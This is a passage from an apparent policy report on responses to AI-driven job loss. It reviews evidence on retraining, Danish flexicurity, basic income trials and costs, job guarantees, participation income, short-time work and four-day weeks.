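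Humlum and Plato's *Reskilling and Resilience* found that retraining also prevented one case of depression for every three injured workers, and that their partners benefited just as much. In the earlier study, mental health generally improved before income rose. The prospect of work seems to have helped people before they had a job, which fits the evidence that a job provides more than pay.

These returns are high because the injured workers had such poor prospects without the degrees. Humlum and colleagues calculate that giving the same degrees to uninjured workers would barely change their lifetime income and would lose the government money. A displaced receptionist who can still earn $32,000 falls somewhere between these two groups, so a government should not expect to get back four times what it spends on retraining her.

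Whether retraining helps also depends on the kind of work it leads to. Carpenters benefited because they moved from physical work to desk work. Injured nursing assistants could enter nursing degrees, but this did not help them, probably because nursing is also physically demanding. The new occupation has to avoid whatever forced the worker out of the old one. Someone who loses a desk job to AI may need to move into physical work, so the physical side of nursing could be an advantage. The Danish data end in 2017, so they can't show whether desk jobs will remain a safe option.

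### Denmark's flexicurity

Danish workers retrain within a system known as flexicurity. Firms can dismiss people fairly easily, but the state generously supports those who lose their jobs. In return, the unemployed must take part in programmes to get them back to work.

A Danish medical practice that buys booking software can let a receptionist go without first proving that it tried to retrain her, which a Chinese employer might have to do. If she belongs to an unemployment insurance fund, she can receive up to 90% of her former pay, subject to a ceiling, for up to two years, as Claus Kreiner and Michael Svarer explain in *Danish Flexicurity* (2022). She has to meet caseworkers, apply for jobs and accept courses or work placements.

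Generous benefits, compulsory programmes and easy dismissal depend on each other. Generous benefits alone would give a laid-off worker a reason to delay going back to work, which the compulsory programmes counteract. If dismissal were easy and she had no other support, she would bear the financial loss from her employer's decision. Easy dismissal also makes hiring less risky for employers, which may help young people looking for a first job.

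Humlum and colleagues note that American dismissal rules are about as flexible as Denmark's, so the main difference is in the other two parts of the Danish system. Before the pandemic, Denmark spent close to 2% of its GDP on active labour market programmes and the United States about 0.1%, according to OECD figures. Matching Denmark's share would cost the United States roughly $600 billion a year. A government that copied only Denmark's flexible dismissal rules would avoid this kind of spending but end up with something close to the American system.

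Flexicurity comes closest in practice to letting firms automate while protecting the people who lose out. It may be one reason displaced workers in Denmark lose less in earnings than those in southern Europe, but not everyone retrains under it. Even with free tuition and income support, only about 13% of injured Danes had enrolled in a degree within ten years of their accident, and hardly any had taken shorter courses.

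### Older workers

Age explains much of this reluctance. About 30% of injured Danes in their 20s and 30s went back to school, compared with 7% of those in their 40s and almost nobody over 50, according to the American Economic Association's *Rebuilding careers* (2025). In the WIOA data, the share of participants who improved falls from 75% among teenagers to 47% among people in their early 60s.

Some of this is sensible. Suppose a four-year degree costs a displaced clerk $32,000 a year in lost pay, or $128,000 in all, and then raises her pay by $16,000 a year. Ignoring tuition and taxes, she needs to work for eight years after graduating to break even. A clerk who starts the degree at 35 breaks even at 47, but one who starts at 55 breaks even at 67, when she may already have retired.

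Many people in their 40s who would gain from retraining do not enrol. Humlum and colleagues estimate that subsidies would pay for themselves for about a third of injured Danes aged 40 to 50, but only 6% retrain. Student counsellors and caseworkers told them that many older workers do not know which courses are open to them. Better advice would be a cheap first step. For a 60-year-old, wage insurance or a short course is usually a better use of money than a degree.

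### Other people looking for the same job

A programme can help everyone who takes part without reducing unemployment. Suppose 20 people apply for ten jobs, and a government coaches ten of them so well that they get all the jobs. A study comparing the coached and uncoached applicants would find that coaching was a complete success, but ten people would be out of work with or without it.

Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested whether helping some jobseekers in France hurt others' chances of finding work in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013). Across 235 local areas, they randomly varied the share of young, educated jobseekers who were offered intensive help with their search. Those who got the offer were more likely to find stable work, but partly at the expense of those who did not, especially where jobs were scarce. Coaching today's graduates for a shrinking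 number of entry-level jobs could likewise help some at the expense of others.

Training can avoid the problem if it prepares people for work that employers cannot otherwise fill. If a hospital has 50 empty nursing posts, a receptionist who becomes a nurse takes nobody's job and leaves one fewer competitor for the remaining reception work. The trials of sector programmes did not measure these effects on other workers, because they compared only people who were offered a place with people who were not. If paid work were scarce in general, there would be few unfilled posts, and retraining would mostly decide who got them.

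### Training for a job that AI takes next

The evidence for retraining reflects the jobs that were available when the programmes were studied. One of the programmes in the Sectoral Employment Impact Study, which began in 2003, trained people in Boston for clerical and medical office jobs in about 20 weeks and raised their earnings by at least 27%. Many people in that kind of work are now highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Year Up's large gains came from IT and business jobs, and hiring of young people has since fallen in occupations like these.

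Among WIOA trainees with usable records, the most common job afterwards was driving heavy lorries, at 16%. In 2018 Hyman cited a White House forecast that 1.3 million lorry drivers would have to compete with self-driving vehicles by 2026. A trainee who believed it might have turned down years of decent wages, but an adviser at a local job centre had no good way to tell whether the forecast would be right.

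Quick, cheap training is the safest choice when nobody can predict demand. A $6,000 course that raises pay by $3,840 a year covers its cost in about 19 months, so it can be worthwhile even if the job disappears after three years. The clerk's degree covers its cost only if the new occupation lasts at least 12 years from the day she enrols. But short courses often lead to poor jobs. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that WIOA steers about 40% of participants into low-paid support work, such as nursing assistance, with little chance of promotion.

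Governments can reduce this problem by letting people train in stages, as Denmark does by counting a carpenter's qualification towards entry to a degree. A receptionist could earn a nursing assistant's certificate in a few months and start work, then use it to enter a nursing degree if hospitals were still short of nurses. If AI had changed the job by then, she would have lost months of training instead of years.

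## A basic income and other cash floors

A receptionist who has used up her unemployment insurance, or who trained for a job that AI then took over, still needs money to live on, as does a graduate who has never been hired. A cash floor keeps people's income above some minimum whatever their work record. The best-known version is a universal basic income, but people often use that name for schemes that work differently.

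### What counts as a basic income

*About basic income*, from the educational charity Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), gives the standard definition. A basic income is a regular payment rather than a one-off grant. It is paid in cash, so recipients decide how to spend it, and it goes to individuals rather than households. Everyone gets it without a means test, so rich people receive as much as poor people, and no one has to work or look for work to qualify.

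Its relatives each drop or change at least one of those conditions:

| Scheme | Who receives money | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Everyone, regularly | The same for every adult |
| Negative income tax | People whose income is below a set level | Less as their income rises |
| Means-tested guaranteed income | People who qualify, usually because their income is low | Often a flat sum, with no work requirement |
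| Capital grant | Everyone, once, for example on reaching adulthood | A lump sum |
| Dividend | Every member of a community, regularly | Varies with the returns on a shared asset |

The ideas are old. Stanford's *What is Basic Income?* traces the capital grant to Thomas Paine in 1797 and the "social dividend" to the economist James Meade in the 1930s. Milton Friedman argued for the negative income tax because he wanted to help poor people without having officials decide who deserved help.

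The differences matter for displaced workers. A clerk who loses her job at 50 may have spent her capital grant at 20, and a means-tested payment could exclude her if her husband earns too much. Nearly all recent American "basic income" pilots have been guaranteed incomes for people who were already poor, so they included few displaced professionals.

### The same incomes at a different gross cost

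A basic income pays the rich and a negative income tax does not, yet the two can leave everyone with exactly the same amount of money. Suppose a country of four people pays each of them a basic income of $12,000 a year and taxes all earnings at 30%. Someone who earns *y* ends up with

12,000 + 0.7*y*

A negative income tax could instead set a break-even point of $40,000 ($12,000 divided by 30%). People earning less would receive 30% of the gap between their earnings and $40,000, and people earning more would pay 30% of the excess.

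| Earnings | Basic income received | Tax paid under the basic income | Negative income tax | Final income under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | Receives $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | Receives $6,000 | $26,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | Pays $18,000 | $82,000 |

The basic income costs $48,000 and the negative income tax costs $18,000. The extra $30,000 is money the government gives to people and takes back from the same people. Friedman knew this, and the World Economic Forum's *The cost of universal basic income might be lower than you think* (2017) quotes his example, in which a basic income of 1,000 with a 20% tax matches a negative income tax with a break-even point of 5,000.

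In practice, a basic income and a negative income tax differ in timing. If the receptionist loses her job in March, her basic income is already arriving and she stops paying tax on wages. Under a negative income tax that the government settles once a year, she might wait until the following spring for a payment. The government could avoid the delay by tracking her earnings every month, but it would need current records for everyone near the break-even point.

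### What it would cost in the United States

The United States has about 267 million adults and 73 million children. A payment of $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child would put a person living alone just above the official poverty line. The gross cost is easy to work out:

(267 million × $16,000) + (73 million × $8,000) ≈ $4.9 trillion

That is about 17% of GDP. Suppose the government recovers the payment by taxing a household's other income at 50% until the household has repaid everything it received. A single adult with $20,000 of other income would receive $16,000, pay $10,000 and gain $6,000, while one with $32,000 would gain nothing. Based on household incomes in the 2024 census data, the tax would recover $4.1 trillion and reduce the cost to about $0.78 trillion, or 2.7% of GDP.

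The lower figure, $0.78 trillion, is the better measure of how much money moves from some people to others. Someone would still have to pay it, though, and it depends on a very high tax rate. A low-paid worker would pay this 50% tax on top of existing income and payroll taxes, and might keep only about 30 cents of an extra dollar. Cutting the rate to 25% would let her keep more, but would also raise the single person's break-even point to $64,000 and make the scheme much more expensive.

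Under this floor, a receptionist who lives alone would gain nothing if her pay fell from $40,000 to $32,000, because the tax would take back the whole payment at both wages. If she found no work, she would have $16,000, or 40% of her old pay.

The gross cost is the same in good years and bad, but the net cost rises when people lose work. If five million single people who each earned more than $32,000 lost all their income, the net cost would rise by $80 billion without any new law.

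### Three trials and a dividend

The best evidence on how people respond comes from three randomised trials and from Alaska, which has paid its residents a dividend since 1982.

| Programme | Recipients | Payment | Effect on work | Effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years, replacing a benefit | None in year one; about six more days in year two, when other rules also changed | Better, but few people answered the survey |
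| United States, 2020–23 | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | About 4 percentage points fewer in the labour market; 1–2 fewer hours a week | Better in year one, then no difference |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 107 people living alone | €1,200 a month for three years | No change in employment; about 1.3 fewer hours a week | Better throughout, and 18 months afterwards |
| Alaska, since 1982 | Nearly all residents | Usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year | No change in employment; more part-time work | Not part of the main study |

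Finland's trial mainly tested incentives to work. The government randomly selected people on the minimum unemployment benefit, replaced their benefit with a basic income of about the same amount, €560 a month, and dropped the requirement to look for work. Recipients kept the basic income if they found a job. In *Removing Welfare Traps*, Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021) calculate that taking a job at €2,000 a month would have left the average recipient about €1,150 a month better off, compared with €690 under the normal rules.

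In the first year, this much stronger incentive added only 1.5 days of work to the control group's average of 49, an effect indistinguishable from zero. Recipients also kept using employment services voluntarily, though Verho and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra payments for taking part. The results contradicted both critics who expected people to stop looking for work and supporters who expected better incentives to get many more people into jobs. Many recipients had been unemployed for a long time, and a third had only a basic education.

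Recipients reported less mental strain and more trust in other people, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020). Those who stayed out of work had no more money than before, so any improvement must have come from the lack of conditions or from greater security. But the ministry relied on one telephone survey, which only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered.

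The American trial gave people extra money instead of replacing a benefit. OpenResearch, a non-profit whose funders included OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, ran it in Illinois and Texas with people aged 21 to 40 whose household income averaged about $29,900. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents.

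Recipients' next jobs were no better in pay or conditions, although supporters often hope that cash will let people hold out for better ones. Their spells out of work did last longer, at 8.6 months compared with 7.8 in the control group. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Some younger recipients may have studied more, although the evidence for that is weak.

Germany's trial is the most favourable to a basic income. About 140,000 private donors funded it, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether people worked. About 3% of recipients moved to part-time jobs, and a similar share entered training or education. Shorter hours cost the government about €90 in lost tax and social insurance for each monthly payment of €1,200. Both the public and academic experts had expected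 people to cut their work much more, WU Vienna reports.

However, the German trial had only 107 recipients, so it could not rule out a fall in employment of up to five points. The American trial's fall of about four points is within that range, which means the two trials' employment results do not contradict each other.

The German and American studies contradict each other on wellbeing. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that the German payments raised life satisfaction by 0.43 standard deviations, mental health by 0.31 and sense of purpose by 0.25. Recipients slept more and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. The American researchers ruled out all but tiny improvements in mental health.

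Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason is that Germans in the trial lived alone and controlled all the money, while American recipients shared theirs with a household averaging three people. Germany's health insurance and stronger safety net may also have helped. Another possible reason is that the Germans saved about a third of the money, roughly €14,400 each by the end, which could explain why they still felt better 18 months later. The trial excluded people on long-term unemployment benefits, and most recipients kept their jobs throughout, so it is weaker evidence that cash can make up for losing a job than that it improves the lives of people who have one.

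### Hundreds of millions of dollars in small pilots

American cities and charities have run many other trials. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which together paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Thirty were randomised and reported effects on employment. The effects ranged from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 20, with an average rise of 0.8. In the four largest pilots, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points.

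The larger trials deserve more weight, because half of the 30 trials paid 151 people or fewer, and chance alone can greatly affect results in groups that small. On average, 37% of participants also dropped out of the data. If people who found work were more willing to answer a final survey than people who had not, a trial could look more successful than it was.

The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 pilots and concludes the opposite, that cash strengthens employment. Full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes, it reports. But the organisation campaigns for guaranteed income and funded some of the early pilots, and its review combines randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. Many pilots also began during the recovery from the pandemic, when more people would have found full-time work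 anyway. The best trials suggest that cash reduces work slightly, though the size of the fall is uncertain.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's payment is universal and permanent, which none of the trials could be. The state invests part of its oil revenue and pays residents some of the returns. Almost anyone who has lived there for a year qualifies, including children. The dividend was $2,072 per person in 2015, and the average family receives about $3,900 a year.

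In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) had no group of Alaskans who went without the payment to compare with, so they built a "synthetic" Alaska from a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. Employment was no lower in the real Alaska than in the synthetic one. The share of people working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher, but Jones and Marinescu could not tell whether full-time workers had cut their hours or people without jobs had taken part-time work.

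Evidence from lottery winners suggests that Alaska's dividend alone should have reduced employment by 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans spend much of it locally, which creates work in shops and restaurants, and Jones and Marinescu calculate that this should have added back about one point. A study by Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn found that larger dividends did reduce the hours people worked, but it compared Alaskans with one another, so it missed any jobs that the spending created across the state.

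The result may not carry over to a basic income large enough to live on. The 2015 dividend came to $173 a month, and few people can leave a job for that. The dividend also comes from investments, so Alaska does not have to tax residents to fund it. A national basic income funded by taxes would reduce some people's spending while increasing other people's, so it could boost local jobs less.

### What the trials could not test

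Small trials can't show how a basic income for everyone would affect rents or wages. If every tenant in a town received an extra $1,000 a month, landlords with few empty flats could raise the rent, but they have no reason to when a thousand recipients are scattered across two large states. Bernhard and colleagues show that, in theory, a basic income could help workers hold out for higher pay or make them more willing to accept a lower-paid job with better conditions. Their trial paid 107 people in a country of more than 80 million, too few for employers to change what they offered.

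No trial has tested the taxes either. Finland's government originally wanted its trial to include people in work, but the tax authority said it could not change its systems in time. In the example with four people, the person earning $100,000 ends up $18,000 worse off. A trial that recruits only the person with no earnings can't show whether the high earner would work less, move her money abroad or vote to end the scheme.

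Short trials could understate or overstate the effect of permanent payments on work. A receptionist who knows the money will stop after three years has good reason to keep her job. But she might also use those years to take time off that she could postpone if the payments were permanent. Corinth and Mayhew add that a permanent income could change how much education people get and what they think of those who don't work. Such changes might take a generation.

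The trials are least informative about a general shortage of paid work. In such a shortage, a fall of four percentage points in participation would matter less, because other people would want the jobs that recipients left. But millions of people might have to live on the payment for decades, and no trial has studied anyone who did.

### Why AI revives the idea

A basic income and similar ideas now have some unexpected supporters. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that Altman wants people to own a share of the productivity AI generates, while Elon Musk has called for a government-funded "Universal High Income". Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has long been cautious about a basic income but now says it deserves serious consideration, according to *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* (Mureithi, 2026). His digital minister,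 Karsten Wildberger, has suggested it could cushion the disruption.

One argument for a basic income is that it helps people quickly. If the scheme already exists, a receptionist who loses her job is paid that month without anyone having to approve a claim. A government that waits for a crisis to set up the scheme loses this advantage, because it must first find every recipient and pass taxes to fund the payments. Congress did approve payments of $1,200 per adult in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, but it borrowed the money rather than raising taxes.

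A worker can receive a basic income without proving why she lost her job, which applicants for Trade Adjustment Assistance had to do. A basic income also reaches people whom unemployment insurance misses, such as new graduates and self-employed translators whose clients now use AI.

Cash also lets people who need help choose how to use it, whether to move, study, care for a parent or start a business. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, complains in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* (2026) that people lose unemployment insurance if they start a business or return to study. An unconditional payment would continue in both cases. American recipients in the OpenResearch trial were more likely to move to another local labour market, though on average not to a better one.

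The futurist Martin Ford, whom Mureithi cites, argues more broadly that if jobs no longer give people the income to buy what firms produce, they must get it from somewhere else. This argument is strong if there is a general shortage of work, but it doesn't do much to justify paying everybody now, when American unemployment is 4.0%.

### Too small for some, unnecessary for others

The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards thinks a basic income would not address what frightens workers about AI. *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income* (Edwards, 2026) argues that AI threatens well-paid jobs with good benefits, which are already rare. The top tenth of American workers earn about $250,000 a year on average, and everyone else about $45,000. A payment of $16,000 would replace only a fifth of a developer's $80,000 salary and would not include health insurance. Edwards prefers a new unemployment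 programme, stronger unions, free childcare and automatic enrolment in public health insurance. Altman has written that "the government will just have to give these people money", but she rejects the assumption that nothing can be done to keep them in work.

Defenders can reply that a floor does not have to replace a salary, because a government can keep earnings-related insurance on top of it. In the invented state where unemployment insurance pays the developer at most $500 a week, adding $16,000 a year would raise her income while unemployed from about a third of her old salary to just over half, as long as the government did not tax the insurance to recover the basic income. In Finland's trial, by contrast, officials deducted the basic income from recipients' other benefits. Paying for both would make the scheme more expensive.

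A second complaint is that a universal payment gives money to people who have lost nothing. Supporters usually reply that taxes take the money back from anyone who is well off, and the American figures support this. But about 130 million people would still gain from that scheme, and AI would have displaced very few of them. If all 6.1 million highly exposed American workers who are poorly placed to adapt lost their jobs and shared the $0.78 trillion, each would receive about $128,000 a year.

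Many supporters consider that comparison irrelevant. Mureithi distinguishes between compensating people whose jobs AI takes and giving everyone a share of the wealth it creates. On the second view, a low-paid cleaner has a claim whether or not AI affects her job. That may be a good reason to reduce poverty, but a government that aims to help displaced clerks would do more for each of them with insurance. This objection to a basic income weakens as displacement spreads, because fewer people would then be getting money they didn't need.

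Raimondo's main objection is that "a job is so much more than a paycheck". She does not want a country where a few people work and the rest live on a government cheque. Her organisation, Raise Us, has about $500 million to test other ways of helping workers into new jobs. Much of the money comes from companies such as Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

The trials provide evidence against part of this objection. Most people who could find work kept working, and the German recipients felt a greater sense of purpose. Cash can also make unpaid work easier to afford, and some recipients in Finland told interviewers that it had helped them volunteer or care for relatives. But the interviews suggest that it mostly helped people who were already active do more, and did not solve the problems of those whose lives were already difficult. Displaced workers who want the routine and company of a job would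 still need someone to hire them.

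## Public jobs, shorter hours and public services

A government could hire displaced workers, encourage employers to spread the remaining work over more people, or provide some of what people now get through a job, such as health insurance in the United States. Like cash payments, these policies cost money, but they address losses that cash only partly makes up for.

### Work for anyone who wants it

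A job guarantee is a government promise of paid work to anyone who wants it and cannot find it. A receptionist who could not find work could go to a public office and get a job at a fixed wage. The office would have to give her one however many people it had already placed, so the number of guaranteed jobs would rise when private employers cut back and fall when they hired again. The fixed wage would also act as a minimum for private pay, since nobody would have to accept less.

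Three other policies resemble a job guarantee:

| Policy | Who gets a place | If she says no |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | Anyone who wants work and cannot find it | She keeps any benefit she was already receiving |
| Workfare | People claiming benefits | She can lose her benefit |
| Ordinary public hiring | The best applicants for a limited number of posts | Someone else gets the post |
| Participation income | Anyone who works, looks for work, studies, cares for someone or volunteers | She gets no payment |

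The same gardening job can be a guarantee or workfare, depending on whether she can refuse it without losing her benefit.

### The pilot in Gramatneusiedl

The first experimental test of a job guarantee in a rich country took place in Gramatneusiedl, the Austrian municipality that includes Marienthal, where Jahoda and her colleagues studied unemployment in the 1930s. Kasy and Lehner helped the regional employment service design the pilot, then evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

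From October 2020 to March 2024, the service offered a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. People had to attend about eight weeks of preparation but could then refuse the job without losing benefits, though nobody who got an offer did. Some joined private firms, and the service paid all their labour costs for the first three months and two-thirds for the next nine. A larger number worked for a new social enterprise that restored furniture, maintained public gardens and helped elderly residents. The minimum wage was around €1,500 a month, less than half the local average.

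Kasy and Lehner paired the first 62 participants by similar age, schooling, health and work history, then randomly chose one member of each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the first group had started, its average income was €1,280 a month, compared with €888 in the group still waiting. Wellbeing, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.73 in the first group and 0.58 in the second. An index of what a job provides, based on Jahoda's list, was also higher in the first group, mainly because people felt less financial strain and more recognition from others. Anxiety, depression and physical health showed no clear change. These figures cover everyone assigned to the first group, including people who were not yet working, so the effect of having a job may have been about twice as large.

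Unlike the refugee experiment, the pilot could not separate the effect of having a job from the effect of its pay. The Treasury's formula implies that raising income from €888 to €1,280 adds about 0.7 points to life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. If the Austrian scale works similarly, participants gained about 1.5 points, so money might explain about half of the improvement. This estimate is rough because just over 40 people answered most of the survey questions.

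A second comparison, with unemployed people in three similar towns, suggests that the gains lasted at least another year, though only about a third of the people in those towns responded. Over the whole pilot, participants averaged 771 days in work, compared with 216 in the other towns. Subsidised jobs accounted for nearly all of the difference. The pilot therefore mostly gave people work while it ran, and did much less to move them into ordinary jobs.

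A guarantee could harm other people by replacing existing jobs, or lead the newly unemployed to wait for a guaranteed post. To look for these effects, Kasy and Lehner compared Gramatneusiedl with a synthetic version of the town built from similar towns. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, and short-term unemployment did not rise noticeably. People in their first nine months of unemployment found work faster than in the comparison towns, whereas waiting for a guaranteed post would have slowed them down. Total unemployment fell by about one point, but roughly three in ten of the comparison towns did as well without a guarantee, so that fall could be chance.

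Until the end of 2022, the pilot cost the employment system €388 a month more per participant than ordinary support, and participants' incomes rose by €390. Any gain in wellbeing beyond what the extra income provided therefore came at no additional cost, and the government recovered some of the spending through taxes.

Matching these results in a national scheme would be harder. Only 112 people were eligible over three and a half years, so staff could fit jobs to each person's health and interests. The nine-month wait is also long, since the danger to health is greatest soon after a job loss. India's rural employment guarantee is far larger, and Kasy and Lehner cite research that found a reform of it raised incomes without reducing private employment. But the Indian scheme offers manual work to poor villagers, so little can be inferred from it about what work an office clerk would accept.

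### A year in a New Deal camp

An older American programme shows how long the effects of a public job can take to appear. The Civilian Conservation Corps employed three million young men between 1933 and 1942, mostly to plant forests, build parks and repair land damaged by drought. They lived in camps under army supervision, worked 40 hours a week and earned $30 a month, of which $25 went to their families. *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program* (Aizer, Early and colleagues, 2024) linked the records of about 25,000 participants in Colorado and New Mexico to later census, earnings and death records.

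A year in the corps added about a year to a man's life and 5.2% to his lifetime earnings. The average stay was shorter and raised lifetime earnings by 4.6%. In the short run, longer service improved neither employment nor wages, so an evaluation that stopped after five years would have shown no benefit in the labour market. The difference in death rates appeared only after age 55.

Aizer and colleagues had no suitable comparison group of men who had never joined, so they compared men who served longer with men who served less. Men who left early because they were ill or had found a good job could distort that comparison. The result changed little when the researchers adjusted for family background, used camp closures as a source of chance variation, or corrected for bias with data from a randomised trial of Job Corps, a modern successor.

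The work itself may not have been the main cause. Many recruits arrived undernourished and poorly educated, and the camps gave them food, medical care and lessons. Those who served longer grew taller and were more likely to move to healthier, better-paid areas. A graduate who cannot find an entry-level job in 2026 probably has enough to eat, so she would have less to gain from the same programme. The original programme cost about $18,000 a year per man in 2022 prices.

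### Kuwait's public payroll

Gulf governments have gone furthest in using public jobs to share wealth that takes few people to produce. Kuwait's state "employs nearly all Kuwaitis", according to the IMF's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), and the World Bank puts the share at more than 80%. Derasat's *Shrinking the Public Sector in the GCC* reports that in most Gulf states, over half of employed citizens have worked in the public sector, compared with about 20% of all workers in advanced economies.

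Public wages take up 41% of government spending in Kuwait and are higher than private wages by a similar percentage, according to Argaam Weekend's *Evaluating the Fiscal Impact of Public Sector Compensation in Kuwait*. The World Bank's *Tackling the public sector wage bill in the GCC* explains that high pay, long holidays and short hours draw educated citizens away from private firms, which must then pay citizens more or recruit abroad. The IMF advises Kuwait to narrow the pay gap gradually and cap hiring.

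The promise of a government job has already weakened in Gulf states with less oil money per person. Hertog (2023) writes in *The end of the old social contract in the Gulf* that young people in Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia have lost the "de facto government job guarantee" that their parents had. They also struggle in the private sector, where they compete with low-paid migrants.

The job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl avoided the Gulf's problem by paying the lowest legal wage for each occupation, so people still had reason to take a better private job. But a guarantee that pays too little to attract workers from private firms cannot restore a laid-off software developer's income. If private jobs became scarce across the economy, higher public pay would do less damage because public employers would be drawing staff away from fewer firms.

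### A payment for taking part

Some useful activities don't need an employer. A displaced receptionist might spend 30 hours a week looking after her mother, which would leave no time for a guaranteed job. In *The Case for a Participation Income*, the British economist Atkinson (1996) proposed paying people like her a basic income on condition that they contribute to society. He thought voters would reject an unconditional payment. He wanted the participation income to supplement social insurance and reduce reliance on means-tested benefits.

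His broad definition of participation included paid work, looking for work, approved study, caring for dependants and approved volunteering. People who were too ill or disabled to work would also qualify. De Wispelaere and Stirton (2007), in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income*, argue that no government could enforce such a condition well. If officials accept almost anything, the scheme becomes a basic income with added paperwork. If they accept only a short list of activities, it becomes workfare. If they keep the list long and check it properly, they have to verify the unpaid activities of millions of people, such as whether someone spent ten hours last week visiting a neighbour.

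Strict checks can take benefits away from people who qualify for them. In 2018, Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to report 80 hours a month of work, training or volunteering. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found in *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2019) that more than 95% of the people subject to the rule already met it or should have been exempt. Thousands lost their insurance anyway, and employment did not rise.

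Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, points out that the scheme's effects depend on what counts as useful and who decides. At worst, he thinks, it could be as oppressive as "the most tyrannical labor exchange". It would probably work best with loose checks, because most people would qualify and paying the few cheats would cost less than catching them. The condition would then do little except reassure voters, which was a large part of Atkinson's reason for having one.

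### Short-time work for a temporary fall in demand

Employers can also cut hours instead of jobs. Under short-time work, a firm with a temporary shortage of work reduces everyone's hours, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Germany's scheme normally replaces 60% of lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents, for up to a year.

Suppose patient numbers fall and a medical practice needs a quarter fewer hours from its four receptionists, who each earn $40,000 a year. Ignoring tax, the two options compare as follows:

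| | One receptionist leaves | All four work 30 hours instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages the practice saves | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Public support, per year | $20,000 (half her pay) | $24,000 (60% of the lost pay) |
| Income of each person affected | $20,000 | $36,000 |

For $4,000 more, the government keeps all four receptionists in work, and the practice doesn't have to recruit when its patients return. But if booking software caused the cut in hours, the practice will still need only three receptionists after a year of subsidies, and the fourth will lose her job then.

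In *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (2023), Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found this difference in Italian data from the Great Recession. They report that short-time work saved many jobs while firms were receiving the subsidy, but weaker firms were more likely to use it. When the fall in demand lasted, the scheme kept workers in those firms and slowed the growth of better ones. For a lasting decline in clerical work, short-time work therefore makes sense mainly as a longer notice period, especially if the receptionist spends her ten free hours a week training for another job.

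### A permanently shorter week

If the work will not return, a government could permanently shorten the normal working week. An employer that needs 4,000 hours of work a week could hire 100 people for 40 hours each or 125 people for 32, as Gene Sperling points out in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, an essay in Democracy Journal. Sperling, who ran the White House's National Economic Council under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, suggests that a large enough rise in productivity could trigger a move to a 32-hour week in American law.

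If a receptionist earning $40,000 a year moves from five days a week to four at the same hourly pay, her income falls to $32,000. That is the same pay cut as in the earlier examples of displacement, though she gains a free day. If her weekly pay stays the same instead, each hour costs her employer 25% more, which makes replacing her more attractive. Both can benefit only if she produces about 25% more per hour and the employer passes that gain on to her.

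Employees in trials of a four-day week have reported better wellbeing. For *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (2025), Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues followed 2,896 employees in six countries, at 141 organisations that cut hours without cutting pay. After six months, the employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health, with no similar change at 12 comparison companies. The organisations had volunteered, so many of them probably expected a shorter week to suit them.

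However, these trials provide little evidence about sharing work. Most of the organisations tried to fit the same work into four days, and an employer that succeeds has no reason to hire anyone else. France made a compulsory cut in 1982, reducing its standard week from 40 hours to 39. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz compared workers whose hours had to fall with similar people already working fewer hours. In *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39* (2002), they estimated that between 2% and 4% of the affected workers lost their jobs because of the change, partly because it raised hourly labour costs.

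Working hours are also hard to transfer from one person to another. If every software developer took Fridays off, a displaced receptionist could not do the Friday programming. Sharing hours works better within an occupation, such as among the practice's four receptionists, and best when those workers want the time off more than the pay they would give up.

Even a very short working week might preserve much of what a job provides. In *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues used a large British survey to follow people as their hours changed. Moving from unemployment into eight hours or less of paid work a week was associated with a clear improvement in mental health, and longer hours brought no further improvement. People who find work may already be recovering, so the job did not necessarily cause all of the improvement. But if the finding holds, a country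 with a general shortage of paid work could give the benefits of having a job to many more people than it could give full-time wages.

### Health cover that ends with the job

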